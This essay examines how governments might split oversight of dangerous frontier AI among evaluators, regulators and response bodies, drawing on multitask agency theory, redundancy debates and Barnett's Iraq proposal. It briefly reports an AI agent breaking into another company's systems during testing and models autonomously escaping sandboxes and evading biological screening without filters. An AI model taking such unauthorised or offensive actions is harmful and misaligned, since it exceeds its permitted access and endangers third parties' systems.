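# Dividing responsibility for dangerous AI capabilities among separate institutions

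## What it means to divide responsibility for dangerous AI

A government can give responsibility for a dangerous technology to one institution or divide it among several. States have done both with nuclear power, offshore oil and chemical weapons. Governments now face the same choice with artificial intelligence, because some frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) have dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause severe harm, such as skilled hacking or help with biological weapons.

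Suppose a company finishes training a frontier model and finds, on testing it, that it can break into well-defended computer networks with nobody guiding it. The model is not yet on sale and no one has come to harm. Even so, there is a good deal to do:

1. Test the model, to learn how well it hacks and whether its safeguards hold.
2. Decide whether to release it, to whom and with what limits.
3. Warn the owners of exposed systems, and the makers of any software in which the model has found flaws.
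4. Stop an attack, if a user launches one or the model starts one unprompted.
5. Find out who is answerable for the attack.
6. Repair the damage, which includes the trust of the people who relied on the broken service.
7. Support the industry, since the skill that serves a burglar also serves a locksmith.

These jobs suit different people. A tester can spend weeks on a question, but whoever stops an attack may have to decide quickly, with poor information, to cut a hospital's network connection, and answer for it afterwards. The jobs also create conflicting incentives. An official responsible for growing the industry has a reason to interpret a borderline test result leniently, while the official who would have to deal with any harm has a reason to interpret it strictly.

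### The Critical designation

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has had to do several of these jobs in practice. On 7 August 2026 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model called Astra. It published *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September. GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for grading the risks of its models.

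A model reaches that level if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish. In expert-led assessments, Astra built a chain of attacks that escaped a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, then judged them sufficient. It initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported the company's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

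On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, and rated both Critical, the same level as GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra exploited recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine to run code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). These figures are OpenAI's own. A government provided some of its own two weeks later.

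The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, the newer one in a median of 15.4 hours at a cost of $168, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. UK AISI had spent five months on the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would crack it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The conditions somewhat favoured the models, which ran without their safeguards and with no human defenders watching the network. A misconfigured router also gave them a better starting position than intended. The result is therefore better evidence about thinly guarded networks than about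 those with a competent security team on duty.

### Mandates, gaps and handovers

An institution's mandate is its task and its legal powers. UK AISI is an evaluator, a body that tests models for dangerous capabilities, and it has no regulatory powers. It could publish what Astra did to Zero Energy but could not order OpenAI to act on it. Another British body, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), issued the warning. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by Peter Haigh, advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The decision on release stayed with OpenAI, a company in California.

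An overlap is a task that two or more institutions hold at once. One example came from the United States the day after the British results. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, issued a joint statement about discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to them. The discoveries affected some encryption now in use, but the three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat to it. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that on the same day the NSA separately urged those who run classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. The NSA's own text described "a significant threat", which Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quoted alongside the milder wording of the joint statement.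 The two texts are compatible because an adversary can copy encrypted secrets now and read them years later, which matters most to those with the most sensitive secrets. But a hospital's IT manager who read both texts that afternoon had to judge the seriousness of the threat alone.

A gap is a task that no institution is responsible for, or that each believes is another's responsibility. When the firm Irregular tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the model found a flaw that let a malicious app reach private data on a popular mobile operating system. Infobae reports that disclosure to the manufacturer is under way. If Irregular and OpenAI had each assumed that the other would tell the manufacturer, the flaw would have stayed open, even if both were otherwise careful.

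Whole countries have gaps of this kind. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a World Internet Conference report led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), reviewed 24 countries' preparations for the risks of frontier AI. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The review relied on public information, so a country with a good but unpublished procedure would look worse than it is.

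If the attack takes down a hospital's systems, the police will want to preserve evidence, the cyber agency will want to watch the intruder for another hour to see where else it has got in, and the hospital will want to get its wards running again. The lead agency is the institution that decides when several share a task like this. A coordinator has less power. It aligns the institutions without doing their work itself. The British Cabinet Office played something like that role on 12 October 2026, when it published the press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) with UK AISI, the NCSC and a government department. A joint press release is the easiest sort of coordination, and it does not settle who gives way when the police and the hospital disagree.

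A handover is the moment and procedure by which one institution passes the lead to another. The most important one here is from a response body, which exists to act fast and forcefully while a danger is under way, to a rebuilding body, which restores services, order and trust once the acute danger has passed. The two kinds of work overlap in practice, even if the handover is formally a single moment. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists the NCSC's advice, which includes being able to isolate and recover compromised systems while critical services keep running. After an attack on a hospital, for example, somebody must therefore decide when it is safe to reconnect its systems while one team is still hunting the intruder and another is already restoring patient records.

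### Four ways to divide the jobs

Governments can divide responsibility by hazard, with one institution for cyber attacks, another for biological weapons and a third for nuclear weapons. The reason to do so is that a virologist and a network engineer have almost no expertise in common. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows what a specialist can add. SecureBio, which tests models for biological misuse, tried an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with the outer layer of filters switched off. In a test about evading biological screening, the model itself rarely refused requests, although it had refused throughout with all production safeguards on. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. A team looking only for hacking skill would have had no reason to run that test.

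When responsibility is divided by function, each institution does one kind of work across different hazards. One body promotes the industry, and others set standards, test, enforce or investigate. The United States already has part of this division, more by accident than design. Verma, Salha and colleagues, in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the National Institute of Standards and Technology writes a risk framework for AI that it has no authority to impose, while the Federal Trade Commission can enforce the law but only on consumer protection and competition. A deliberate split is attractive because it relieves an institution of the promotion-safety conflict, which arises when one body has orders both to advance an industry and to limit its dangers. The American statement on encryption shows some of this conflict, because the three agencies celebrate their country's lead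 in AI and warn of its consequences on the same page.

Responsibility can be divided by phase, with separate institutions for preventing harm, responding to it and rebuilding afterwards. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh sort risks in a way that supports this. For harms that are frequent and spread quickly, they call above all for prompt containment. For harms that might be hard to reverse, they want testing before deployment, thresholds fixed in advance, and the means to roll a system back or shut it down. Prevention and response require different habits, and an organisation that is good at one may be bad at the other. The drawback of separating them is that the people who do the repairs learn what went wrong, and the people who do the prevention need to know it.

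Finally, responsibility can be divided among state, national and international institutions. A state legislature can often act sooner than a national one, and Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI systems in 2024. Companies that operate across the country then face overlapping sets of rules, which Verma and colleagues count as a drawback. State and national measures can also reinforce each other. Colorado, for example, built the voluntary national risk framework into its own scheme. The case for international institutions is that models spread across borders. Once a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are public, anyone with enough computing power can run it, and no national agency can call it back. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),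 examined the model together in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The four divisions can combine. SecureBio's work sits in one box of each of the first three: biology, testing, before release.

### One agency instead

When responsibility is divided, some tasks can be left to no one, others can be assigned to two institutions at once, and mistakes can happen when work passes from one institution to another. A single agency could do all seven jobs instead. The best argument for this is that there would be one line of command and one accountable head. The person who reads the test result would also decide on release, order the warning and send the response team, so nothing would wait on another institution's reply, and after a failure the legislature would know whom to summon.

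Verma and colleagues, student fellows at Dartmouth College, propose something close to this for the United States. A U.S. Agency for Artificial Intelligence, led by a Secretary, would certify systems before deployment. Low-risk systems would meet transparency requirements, higher-impact ones would undergo audits and human oversight, and a board of experts from several fields would review the most consequential before release. The agency would have some of the Federal Reserve's insulation from short-term politics. They rightly object that existing agencies each regulate AI inside their own sectors, and nobody is responsible for deciding when a general-purpose model is safe to deploy.

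Yet their agency would regulate deployment but not development. OpenAI lists two routes to severe cyber harm, malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, and it applies the second to models still inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during internal testing. An agency whose powers begin at release could not have intervened beforehand. Legislators could extend the mandate to development, but they would find it harder to bring in the police, the hospitals and the owners of every exposed server. A good part of jobs 4 to 6 would therefore stay outside any AI agency's remit, however large the agency.

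Giving all seven jobs to a single agency is also risky because the government may abolish it. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, points out that the American AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, lasted less than two years before the government dismantled and repurposed it. If the institute had held all seven jobs, all of them would have been in doubt at once.

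### Features of AI that bear on the choice

One model can carry several hazards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the November models, covers biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities together. It rates GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cyber and High for the other two, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Wallsten calls such technology "omni-use", meaning that a user can move from a beneficial purpose to a harmful one within a conversation, with no redesign. Dividing responsibility by hazard is therefore workable for testing but awkward for release. If the biology agency approves a model and the cyber agency objects, there is still only one model to release or withhold. A company can limit some functions and sell the rest, as OpenAI did, but the limits are imprecise. OpenAI says the GPT-6.2 models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even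 for permitted cyber work. A change that satisfies the biology agency also produces a model that the cyber agency may not have tested.

Private firms hold most of the expertise. The three American agencies learned of the encryption problem from the companies and assessed it in consultation with them, and Arab News reports that Anthropic made its own latest findings with unreleased models. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh propose assigning responsibility according to each actor's actual control, access to information and ability to respond. That is sensible, but it gives a large share to firms with products to sell. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* observed that with the November release, OpenAI was openly selling capabilities comparable to those it had kept for vetted security teams two weeks earlier. Infobae stressed the tighter default limits. Both descriptions can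 be true. Which matters more depends on how well the limits hold, and OpenAI can judge that better than any outsider. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before deployment. Such institutions would have to work at roughly the pace of SecureBio, which received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release.

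Capabilities also change faster than statutes. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months (for tasks that models complete 80% of the time), and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that two newer models then exceeded that pace. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June 2026 that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). Skills also spread quickly. Open-weight models trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months in the 2025 evaluations that AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites,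 and Haigh now puts the lag at 4 to 6 months, which would put Astra's skills in freely downloadable models during 2027.

Colorado passed its law in 2024, and after amendments and delays it was due to take effect in June 2026. At one doubling every 4.7 months, about five doublings occur in two years. A statute that assigns named hazards at fixed thresholds to named agencies could therefore be written for models that are two years old by the time it takes effect. A statute that assigns functions, and lets the institution set and revise the thresholds, should stay current longer, but it gives unelected officials wide discretion over what counts as dangerous.

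## Why separate agencies can help, and how they fail

Legislators who assign functions to agencies also have to decide which functions belong together. The same agency is often responsible for approving an industry's projects quickly and for preventing its accidents. It is easy to count the approvals an agency issues and measure how long each one takes, but impossible to count the accidents it prevents.

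Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how rewards affect someone who has one task that is easy to measure and another that is hard to measure. Their example is teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Critics fear that these teachers will drill the basic skills that the tests measure and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In the theory, a principal wants work done and an agent does it. Here the legislature can stand for the principal and the agency for the agent, although rewards in government are usually budgets, promotions and praise.

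### One agency with two tasks

In the simplest version, the agency's staff spend t₁ hours on approvals and t₂ hours on preventing accidents. They find both kinds of work equally tiring, so their burden, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on the total hours, and each extra hour adds more to it than the last. The legislature can observe approvals, though imperfectly, and gives a reward, a₁, for each extra hour of approval work that shows up in the figures. It cannot observe prevention at all, so the reward for that, a₂, is zero.

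The next hour costs the staff the same effort wherever they spend it. They will therefore do some of each task only if both pay the same at the margin:

a₁ = a₂ = C′(t₁ + t₂)

C′ is the burden of one more hour. Since a₂ is zero, a₁ must be zero too. If the legislature offers even a small reward for approvals, all the hours go to approvals.

A flat budget is then the best the legislature can do, and it works only because people will do some work without extra reward. Suppose they will work 40 hours a week, and the public benefit is 2√(t₁t₂), where t₁ and t₂ are the hours spent on each task. The benefit is zero if either task gets no time. On a flat budget the legislature can ask for 20 hours of each, for a benefit of 40. With a reward for approvals, the staff might work 50 hours, all on approvals, and the benefit would fall to zero even though the agency looked busier. Holmstrom and Milgrom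 prove the general result for a builder renovating a house. If attention to detail is essential and nobody can measure it, the best contract pays a fixed wage, with no bonus for finishing on time.

The result softens when the two tasks are not perfect substitutes. Let B₁ and B₂ be the public benefit of one more hour on approvals and on prevention. The best reward for approvals then rises and falls with

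B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

where C₁₂ is how much an hour on approvals adds to the burden of the next hour on prevention, and C₂₂ is how fast the burden of prevention grows by itself. If the tasks compete for effort, C₁₂ is positive and the reward should be smaller. If they help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the reward should be larger. An inspector who reads a plant's application closely may learn where the plant is most likely to leak, for instance, and splitting the two tasks would throw that knowledge away.

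### An agency for each task

If one agency handles approvals and another handles prevention, the legislature can reward the first for speed, because its staff have no prevention hours to cut. In the example, if each agency would work 20 hours on a flat budget and a reward raises the approvals agency's hours to 25, the benefit is about 45, before subtracting the cost of the extra hours.

Holmstrom and Milgrom reach much the same arrangement in a model with two identical workers and many small tasks. The best division gives one worker the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the easiest. The worker with the hard-to-measure tasks receives weaker rewards and a lighter load. Rules partly replace rewards. The harder someone's main work is to measure, the more an employer should restrict their side activities. For a safety agency, that might mean barring inspectors from consulting for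 the companies they inspect.

The model assumes that the principal can group tasks in any way, which the paper acknowledges is a caricature. Speed and quality are often parts of the same task. An evaluator who reads a frontier AI model's test results in two days instead of ten is doing the same task faster, and probably worse. So although a government can assign the promotion of AI companies and the testing of their models to different agencies, it cannot divide the speed and care of a single test that way. The American regulators of nuclear power and offshore oil were each once responsible for both promotion and safety, so their histories are a better guide than the model to how much separation helps.

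Separation would also matter less if the legislature could stop rewarding speed, but often it cannot, because the rewards come from elsewhere. Ministers and newspapers hear companies complain about slow approvals. They don't hear from people who would have died in an accident, because those people don't know they were saved.

### Collusion between regulator and company

In the multitask model, the agency neglects part of its job but does not favour the industry. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, drop the assumption that regulators are honest. They show that dividing tasks and sources of information among several regulators can protect against regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the company it oversees.

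Suppose one regulator knows both a company's costs and its safety record. The company has to win over only that regulator, perhaps with the prospect of a well-paid job, and can then hide whatever is most damaging. If two regulators each know half, neither can promise to keep both halves hidden, so each has less discretion to trade for favors. Even if the government cannot convincingly promise to always watch its regulators, it can make corrupt bargains less attractive by dividing information between them.

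Laffont and Martimort find that the result holds under different assumptions about the company's preferences and about who moves first, as long as the regulators make only "safe" offers, which the company would accept whatever its private characteristics. The result doesn't cover regulators that risk making an offer some companies would refuse. The argument also depends on the regulators having separate information, so it is weaker when two agencies both rely on the same incomplete safety report written by the company.

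Separate regulators can have drawbacks even when they are honest. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) compares one regulator with two, one of which acts first. With two, the company profits less from knowing more about its own costs than the government does. This benefits the public, but resources are also allocated less efficiently.

### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

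Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that two workers should never share responsibility for a task. Each would need a reward for it, so each would bear some of the risk that the work is measured wrongly, and the employer would get no more work in return. But their model assumes that an hour from one worker is worth the same as an hour from the other. A second reviewer of a dangerous technology can be worth more than extra hours from the first because the two may make different mistakes.

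Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of dangerous models. If a second reviewer also misses 20%, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2). A third such reviewer would lower that to 0.8%.

But the reviewers may share a blind spot, such as a flawed test that both of them use. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of dangerous models, and a quarter of those misses have a shared cause. Then both reviewers miss the same 5% because of the shared cause, and each misses another 15% for its own reasons. Together they miss about 0.05 + 0.15² = 0.0725, or 7%. Adding a third reviewer with the same blind spot lowers this only to 5.3%, and adding more can't bring it below 5%. Making the first two less alike can help about as much as adding the third. If only a tenth of their misses have a shared cause, the two of them miss 0.02 + 0.18² = 0.0524, or 5.2%.

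UK AISI and CAISI examined the Kimi K3 model together. Each team could learn from the other's methods, and a joint test saves time. But a joint test is worth less than two separate tests if both teams rely on the same set-up.

Reviewers also raise false alarms. *Multiregulation and Development* (Laffont, 2013) follows earlier work by Sah and Stiglitz in distinguishing the probability of accepting something bad from the probability of rejecting something good. Adding a reviewer usually lowers one probability and raises the other, and which one falls depends on who can block. If two reviewers each raise a false alarm over 10% of harmless models, and either can block a release, the chance that both approve a harmless model is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so they block 19% of harmless models. This calculation and the figures below assume that the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

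| Who can block a release | Dangerous models that get through | Harmless models that do not |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 20% | 10% |
| Either of two reviewers | 4% | 19% |
| Two reviewers, only if both object | 36% | 1% |

The value of a second veto depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose 5 out of 100 models are dangerous. One reviewer lets through an average of 1 dangerous model and blocks 9.5 of the 95 harmless ones. Two reviewers, each with a veto, together let through an average of 0.2 dangerous models and block about 18 harmless ones. The second veto therefore blocks nearly 11 harmless models for each additional dangerous one it stops. That is worthwhile if the dangerous model would help someone make a biological weapon and the harmless ones are delayed by a month, but not if the danger is slight or the delay lasts for years.

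Laffont suggests that the United States may have had reasons like these for letting the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private parties all contest mergers.

### The case for overlap and the case against

Martin Landau made the classic argument for overlap in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He begins with a flight whose rudder failed. The pilot used other features of the aircraft to land safely, and told Landau afterwards that the situation had been less ominous than it seemed. Landau writes that a commercial airliner is "a very redundant system", and that this accounts for its reliability and adaptability.

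*Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (Acquisition Talk, 2022) traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann. An engineer can try to make sure that no transistor ever fails, but adding spares is usually far cheaper. Landau thought government reformers had drawn the opposite lesson and wanted to remove every duplicate. Acquisition Talk gives the example of the planning system Robert McNamara brought to the US Defense Department. Its officials looked for duplication, such as the Navy and the Air Force each building fighter aircraft, and replaced it with a single best solution.

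Landau argues, in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), that if an organisation had only the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected". With only one evaluator, nobody has a second result to compare with the first. In *The Arrogance of Optimism*, he and Chisholm call efficiency the "most pernicious doctrine" in public administration. This goes too far, since a spare agency costs money that could pay for better testing, but the point about detecting error seems right, especially for AI, where testers are still learning what to look for.

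Scott Sagan answered the engineers' argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear plants. Sagan warned that extra guards could make the plants less secure, for three reasons:

- An extra part can introduce a fault that disables all the others, which engineers call a common-mode error. An extra guard, for example, is also one more insider who might help an attacker. In a passage that Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, reproduces, Sagan warns that "independence in theory (or in design) is not necessarily independence in fact".
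- People shirk when they think that somebody else is watching.
- People who feel better protected may take more risks, and so overcompensate for the added safety.

Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, had already built shirking into a formal model. A politician decides how many agencies should handle a task, and the agencies, which may want different policies from the politician, choose which policy to pursue or how hard to work. Earlier studies had treated agencies' behaviour as fixed, so they left out the temptation to rely on another agency. This reliance can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. If each of two reviewers relies on the other, and its miss rate rises from 20% to 45% as a result, the chance that both miss a problem is 0.45² = 0.2025, about the same as for one reviewer working alone. But a second agency can also help when the first opposes the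 politician's policy, because the second may still carry it out.

It is uncertain how often overlap backfires in practice. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. Because the simulation was built to test Sagan's hypotheses, it shows that they are coherent but provides little evidence about real plants. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn adds other mechanisms, for example that guards may stop feeling like valued members of a team. He cites interviews suggesting that such effects appeared at some American plants after the nuclear regulator ordered tighter security. But he points out that none of this proves that more guards would bring no substantial benefit; the arguments show only that the number needs careful thought.

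Wood (2026), in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*, judges that closer supervision has a mixed record at best as a remedy for shirking in the American armed services. The services' interests differ from those of the civilians in charge of them and from one another's. When two reviewers assess an AI model, an easier remedy may be to have each record its verdict before seeing the other's. Neither can then leave the work to the other, and anyone can check the records afterwards to see who missed what.

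### Gaps and overlaps in law

The calculations assume that somebody decided to have two reviewers, but in law, overlap is often an accident. Jason Marisam's *Duplicative Delegations* (2011) finds many separate statutes in American law that could reasonably be read as giving the same authority to different agencies. These overlaps are mostly unintended, or side effects of something else Congress wanted.

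Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* traces some of the duplication among agencies to the committees of Congress. Congress splits jurisdiction over a subject among many committees, each with its own preferences and privileges. A committee that wants to act on a problem has good reason to give the work to an agency it oversees, even if another committee's agency is already doing it.

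Jacob Gersen's *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006) classifies divisions of authority by whether an agency's authority is exclusive or shared, and by whether the statutes together cover the whole problem or leave part of it to no agency. One law can therefore create both overlaps and gaps. For example, two agencies might share authority over AI models that a hospital buys, while neither has any over a model that a company uses only on its own premises.

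Overlaps in responsibility tend to come to light because they lead to disputes between agencies. The Federalist Society's *"Agency vs. Agency," and Other Problems of Overlapping Jurisdiction* describes how the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission fought in federal court over which had jurisdiction. A gap causes no such dispute, so it may stay hidden until an accident. An overlap can also hide a gap, since a laboratory that two agencies are legally responsible for inspecting may be inspected by neither.

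Statutes can specify how agencies share power. In *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street*, Gersen (2014) labels two of the schemes in the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform, "either-or enforcement" and "Mother-May-I". Under either-or enforcement, either agency may bring a case. Under Mother-May-I, one agency must go to the other first. For a dangerous AI model, either-or enforcement makes it more likely that some agency acts, while Mother-May-I makes rash action less likely.

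Precise drafting matters more in the United States than it used to. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts presumed that ambiguity in a statute implicitly granted the agency discretion, until the Supreme Court overruled the doctrine in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. *The Gray Area* (Stephenson, 2026) explains that courts may still find an implied grant in particular cases, but that the ruling offered little guidance on how to recognise one. A vague boundary between two AI agencies would therefore be more likely to end up before a judge, who might know little about either agency's work.

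### Three kinds of dependence

Even under a precise statute, the agencies depend on one another's work. In *Organizations in Action* (1967), the sociologist James Thompson distinguished three kinds of dependence between units and matched a method of coordination to each.

With pooled dependence, units contribute to a common result without dealing directly with each other. For example, one team tests a model for biological misuse while another tests it for hacking skill. The teams can coordinate by standardisation, such as testing the same version of the model and grading the risk on the same scale.

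With sequential dependence, one unit's output is another's input. A release decision can't be made until the test result is in, and the owners of exposed systems can't be warned until both are done. Because late testing delays every later step, these units need a plan with dates and an agreed form for what they pass to each other.

With reciprocal dependence, each unit's output is the other's input. During a cyberattack on a hospital, the team restoring records needs to know which servers are clean, and the team hunting the intruder needs to know which servers have just been switched back on. No plan can settle this in advance, so the teams have to adjust to each other as they go. This takes constant communication and is the most demanding kind of coordination.

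Thompson concluded that organisations should put reciprocally dependent units closest together, then sequentially dependent ones, and worry least about where they put units with pooled dependence. By this reasoning, a government loses little by putting biology testers and cyber testers in different agencies, but much more if the people who stop an attack and the people who restore the service have different commanders and no shared control room.

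### Coordination tools and their costs

In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, Freeman and Rossi (2012) recommend better coordination between agencies that share a field, and they examine several tools for it. They think the usual proposal, merging the agencies, will not solve the problems of shared authority, because Congress keeps dividing authority and many issues cross any boundary it could draw. They quote President Obama's joke that the Interior Department looks after salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department looks after them in salt water.

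Consultation is the mildest, and they distinguish five degrees of it:

- With discretionary consultation, an agency may ask another for its view. This costs almost nothing, but a busy or hostile agency can skip it.
- With mandatory consultation, it has to ask. Every decision takes longer, and the agency can still ignore the reply.
- Under a public response requirement, it has to answer the other agency's advice in public. That makes ignoring the advice embarrassing, at a price in staff time, and it gives anyone who sues a written record of the disagreement.
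- Under a default position requirement, the other agency's advice prevails unless the first agency can justify departing from it. Power shifts towards an adviser who may not have to answer for the consequences.
- Under a concurrence requirement, the other agency has to agree. This is a veto, so it brings the false alarms of the second row of the table, 19% instead of 10%.

Agencies can also agree on who will do what, usually in a memorandum of understanding. These agreements need no new statute and the parties can revise them easily, but this also makes them weak. An agency that changes its mind may face no penalty, and outsiders may not know the agreement exists. Freeman and Rossi want the memoranda to be more visible. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements in how agencies work, took up their study in *Improving Agency Coordination*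 (2012). Among other measures, ACUS asks agencies to track the results and costs of coordination and to evaluate at least some of it afterwards.

Agencies can go further and write rules jointly. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Transportation wrote fuel efficiency and greenhouse gas standards together, so carmakers did not have to reconcile two agencies' separate work. This is harder for the agencies, because two staffs with different statutes have to agree on one text and can move only as fast as the slower staff. Joint rules can also reduce safety, because two agencies that write one rule from one analysis will make the same mistakes, which loses part of the benefit of having two.

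Finally, a president or prime minister can direct the agencies from the centre, through policy councils or by reviewing their rules. Freeman and Rossi strongly favour this. Freeman worked on energy and climate policy in the White House in 2009 and 2010, and on some of the initiatives the article describes, so she is partly judging her own work. They concede that central direction is often politically contentious and must stay within limits that Congress sets. It also depends on who holds office. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* notes that the general American laws on administrative procedure contain no explicit procedure or mandate for agencies to make policy together. Obama's 2011 executive order stressed coordination but did not require it.

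The softer tools work only between agencies that want to cooperate. In a draft recommendation, ACUS (2012) warned that agencies need an internal or external incentive to coordinate, and that a central coordinator is needed when conflict is high or an agency will not or cannot take part. Coordination also takes staff, whom each agency would rather keep for its own work. ACUS therefore urged the White House budget office to recognise that agencies need enough resources to take part. For example, an evaluator with thirty specialists loses a tenth of its capacity to test models if it sends three of them to interagency meetings.

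## Fighting and rebuilding: the United States in Iraq

An army that topples a government has to keep fighting while others restore water and electricity. By Thompson's reasoning, those two groups should sit close together because they depend on each other from hour to hour. Thomas Barnett, a strategist who advised the US Defense Department from 2001 to 2003, wanted to put them in separate forces. In *The Pentagon's New Map* (2004), he looked for a successor to the Cold War policy of containment. Barnett thought that mass violence and terrorism came mainly from places cut off from the rest of the world, and that the lasting solution was to bring them into its economy and society. He thought an army could remove a dictator but was badly suited to the work that followed.

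### Barnett's two forces

Barnett's "Leviathan" force, which shares its name with the all-powerful sovereign in Thomas Hobbes's political theory, is a response body that would win wars. His "SysAdmin" force, short for system administrator, is a rebuilding body that would also keep the peace. In a 2005 talk, *Let's rethink America's military strategy*, he described how the two forces would differ.

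| | Leviathan | SysAdmin |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Young, unmarried, mostly men | Older and better educated, with more women and more parents |
| Careers | Win promotion or leave | Come and go |
| Legal limits | Outside the International Criminal Court, and subject to the limits on using troops inside the United States | Under the Court, and free of those domestic limits |
| Partners | Britain and its former colonies | A wider range of countries, international organisations, charities and contractors |
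| Main cooperation | Between the armed services | Between government agencies |
| Tempo | Fights occasionally and leaves at once | Never comes home |

His most vivid reason for the split is that the same 19-year-old soldier cannot hand out aid, shoot back and hand out aid again, day after day. An army can train a 19-year-old to fight, but peacekeeping takes experience and is closer to the work of a 40-year-old police officer. This is a good argument for using different people but a weaker one for using different institutions, since a police force can employ both armed officers and detectives under one chief.

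His argument about money is better. He says that in the 1990s the Pentagon kept buying equipment for a war against a major power, while its troops spent the decade on what the Army called "military operations other than war". Barnett took the label to mean "We don't want to do this". Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict a similar preference for fighting wars, because a quick victory is easier to measure than the prevention of an insurgency. Barnett also said that the United States had, in effect, a Secretary of War but no "Secretary of Everything Else" to answer for the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib.

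Barnett would give tanks and bombers to the Leviathan, and civil affairs units and most of the National Guard and reserves to the SysAdmin. Aircraft carriers and long-range transport planes would serve both. The Marines would also join the SysAdmin, where their job would be to kill anyone who shot at the people handing out aid, not to hand it out themselves. He would build the SysAdmin inside the military, then make perhaps two-thirds of it civilian and bring in other countries. An international reconstruction fund, modelled on the International Monetary Fund, would mean the United States did not have to ask for contributions each time.

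Barnett's main rule was that no government should start a war without a SysAdmin effort ready to follow immediately. In Iraq, he said, 250,000 troops should have come in right after the invasion, which would have prevented the looting and the insurgency. Nobody can test that claim, and it sounds too confident. It is also unclear where the troops would have come from. By his own account, the United States asked India for 17,000 peacekeepers and Russia for 40,000, and both refused. The Indians told him they doubted that the Americans could manage the transition. A rebuilding force with a good record might attract partners, but someone would first have to build the force, and it would have to earn that record.

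### One department takes charge

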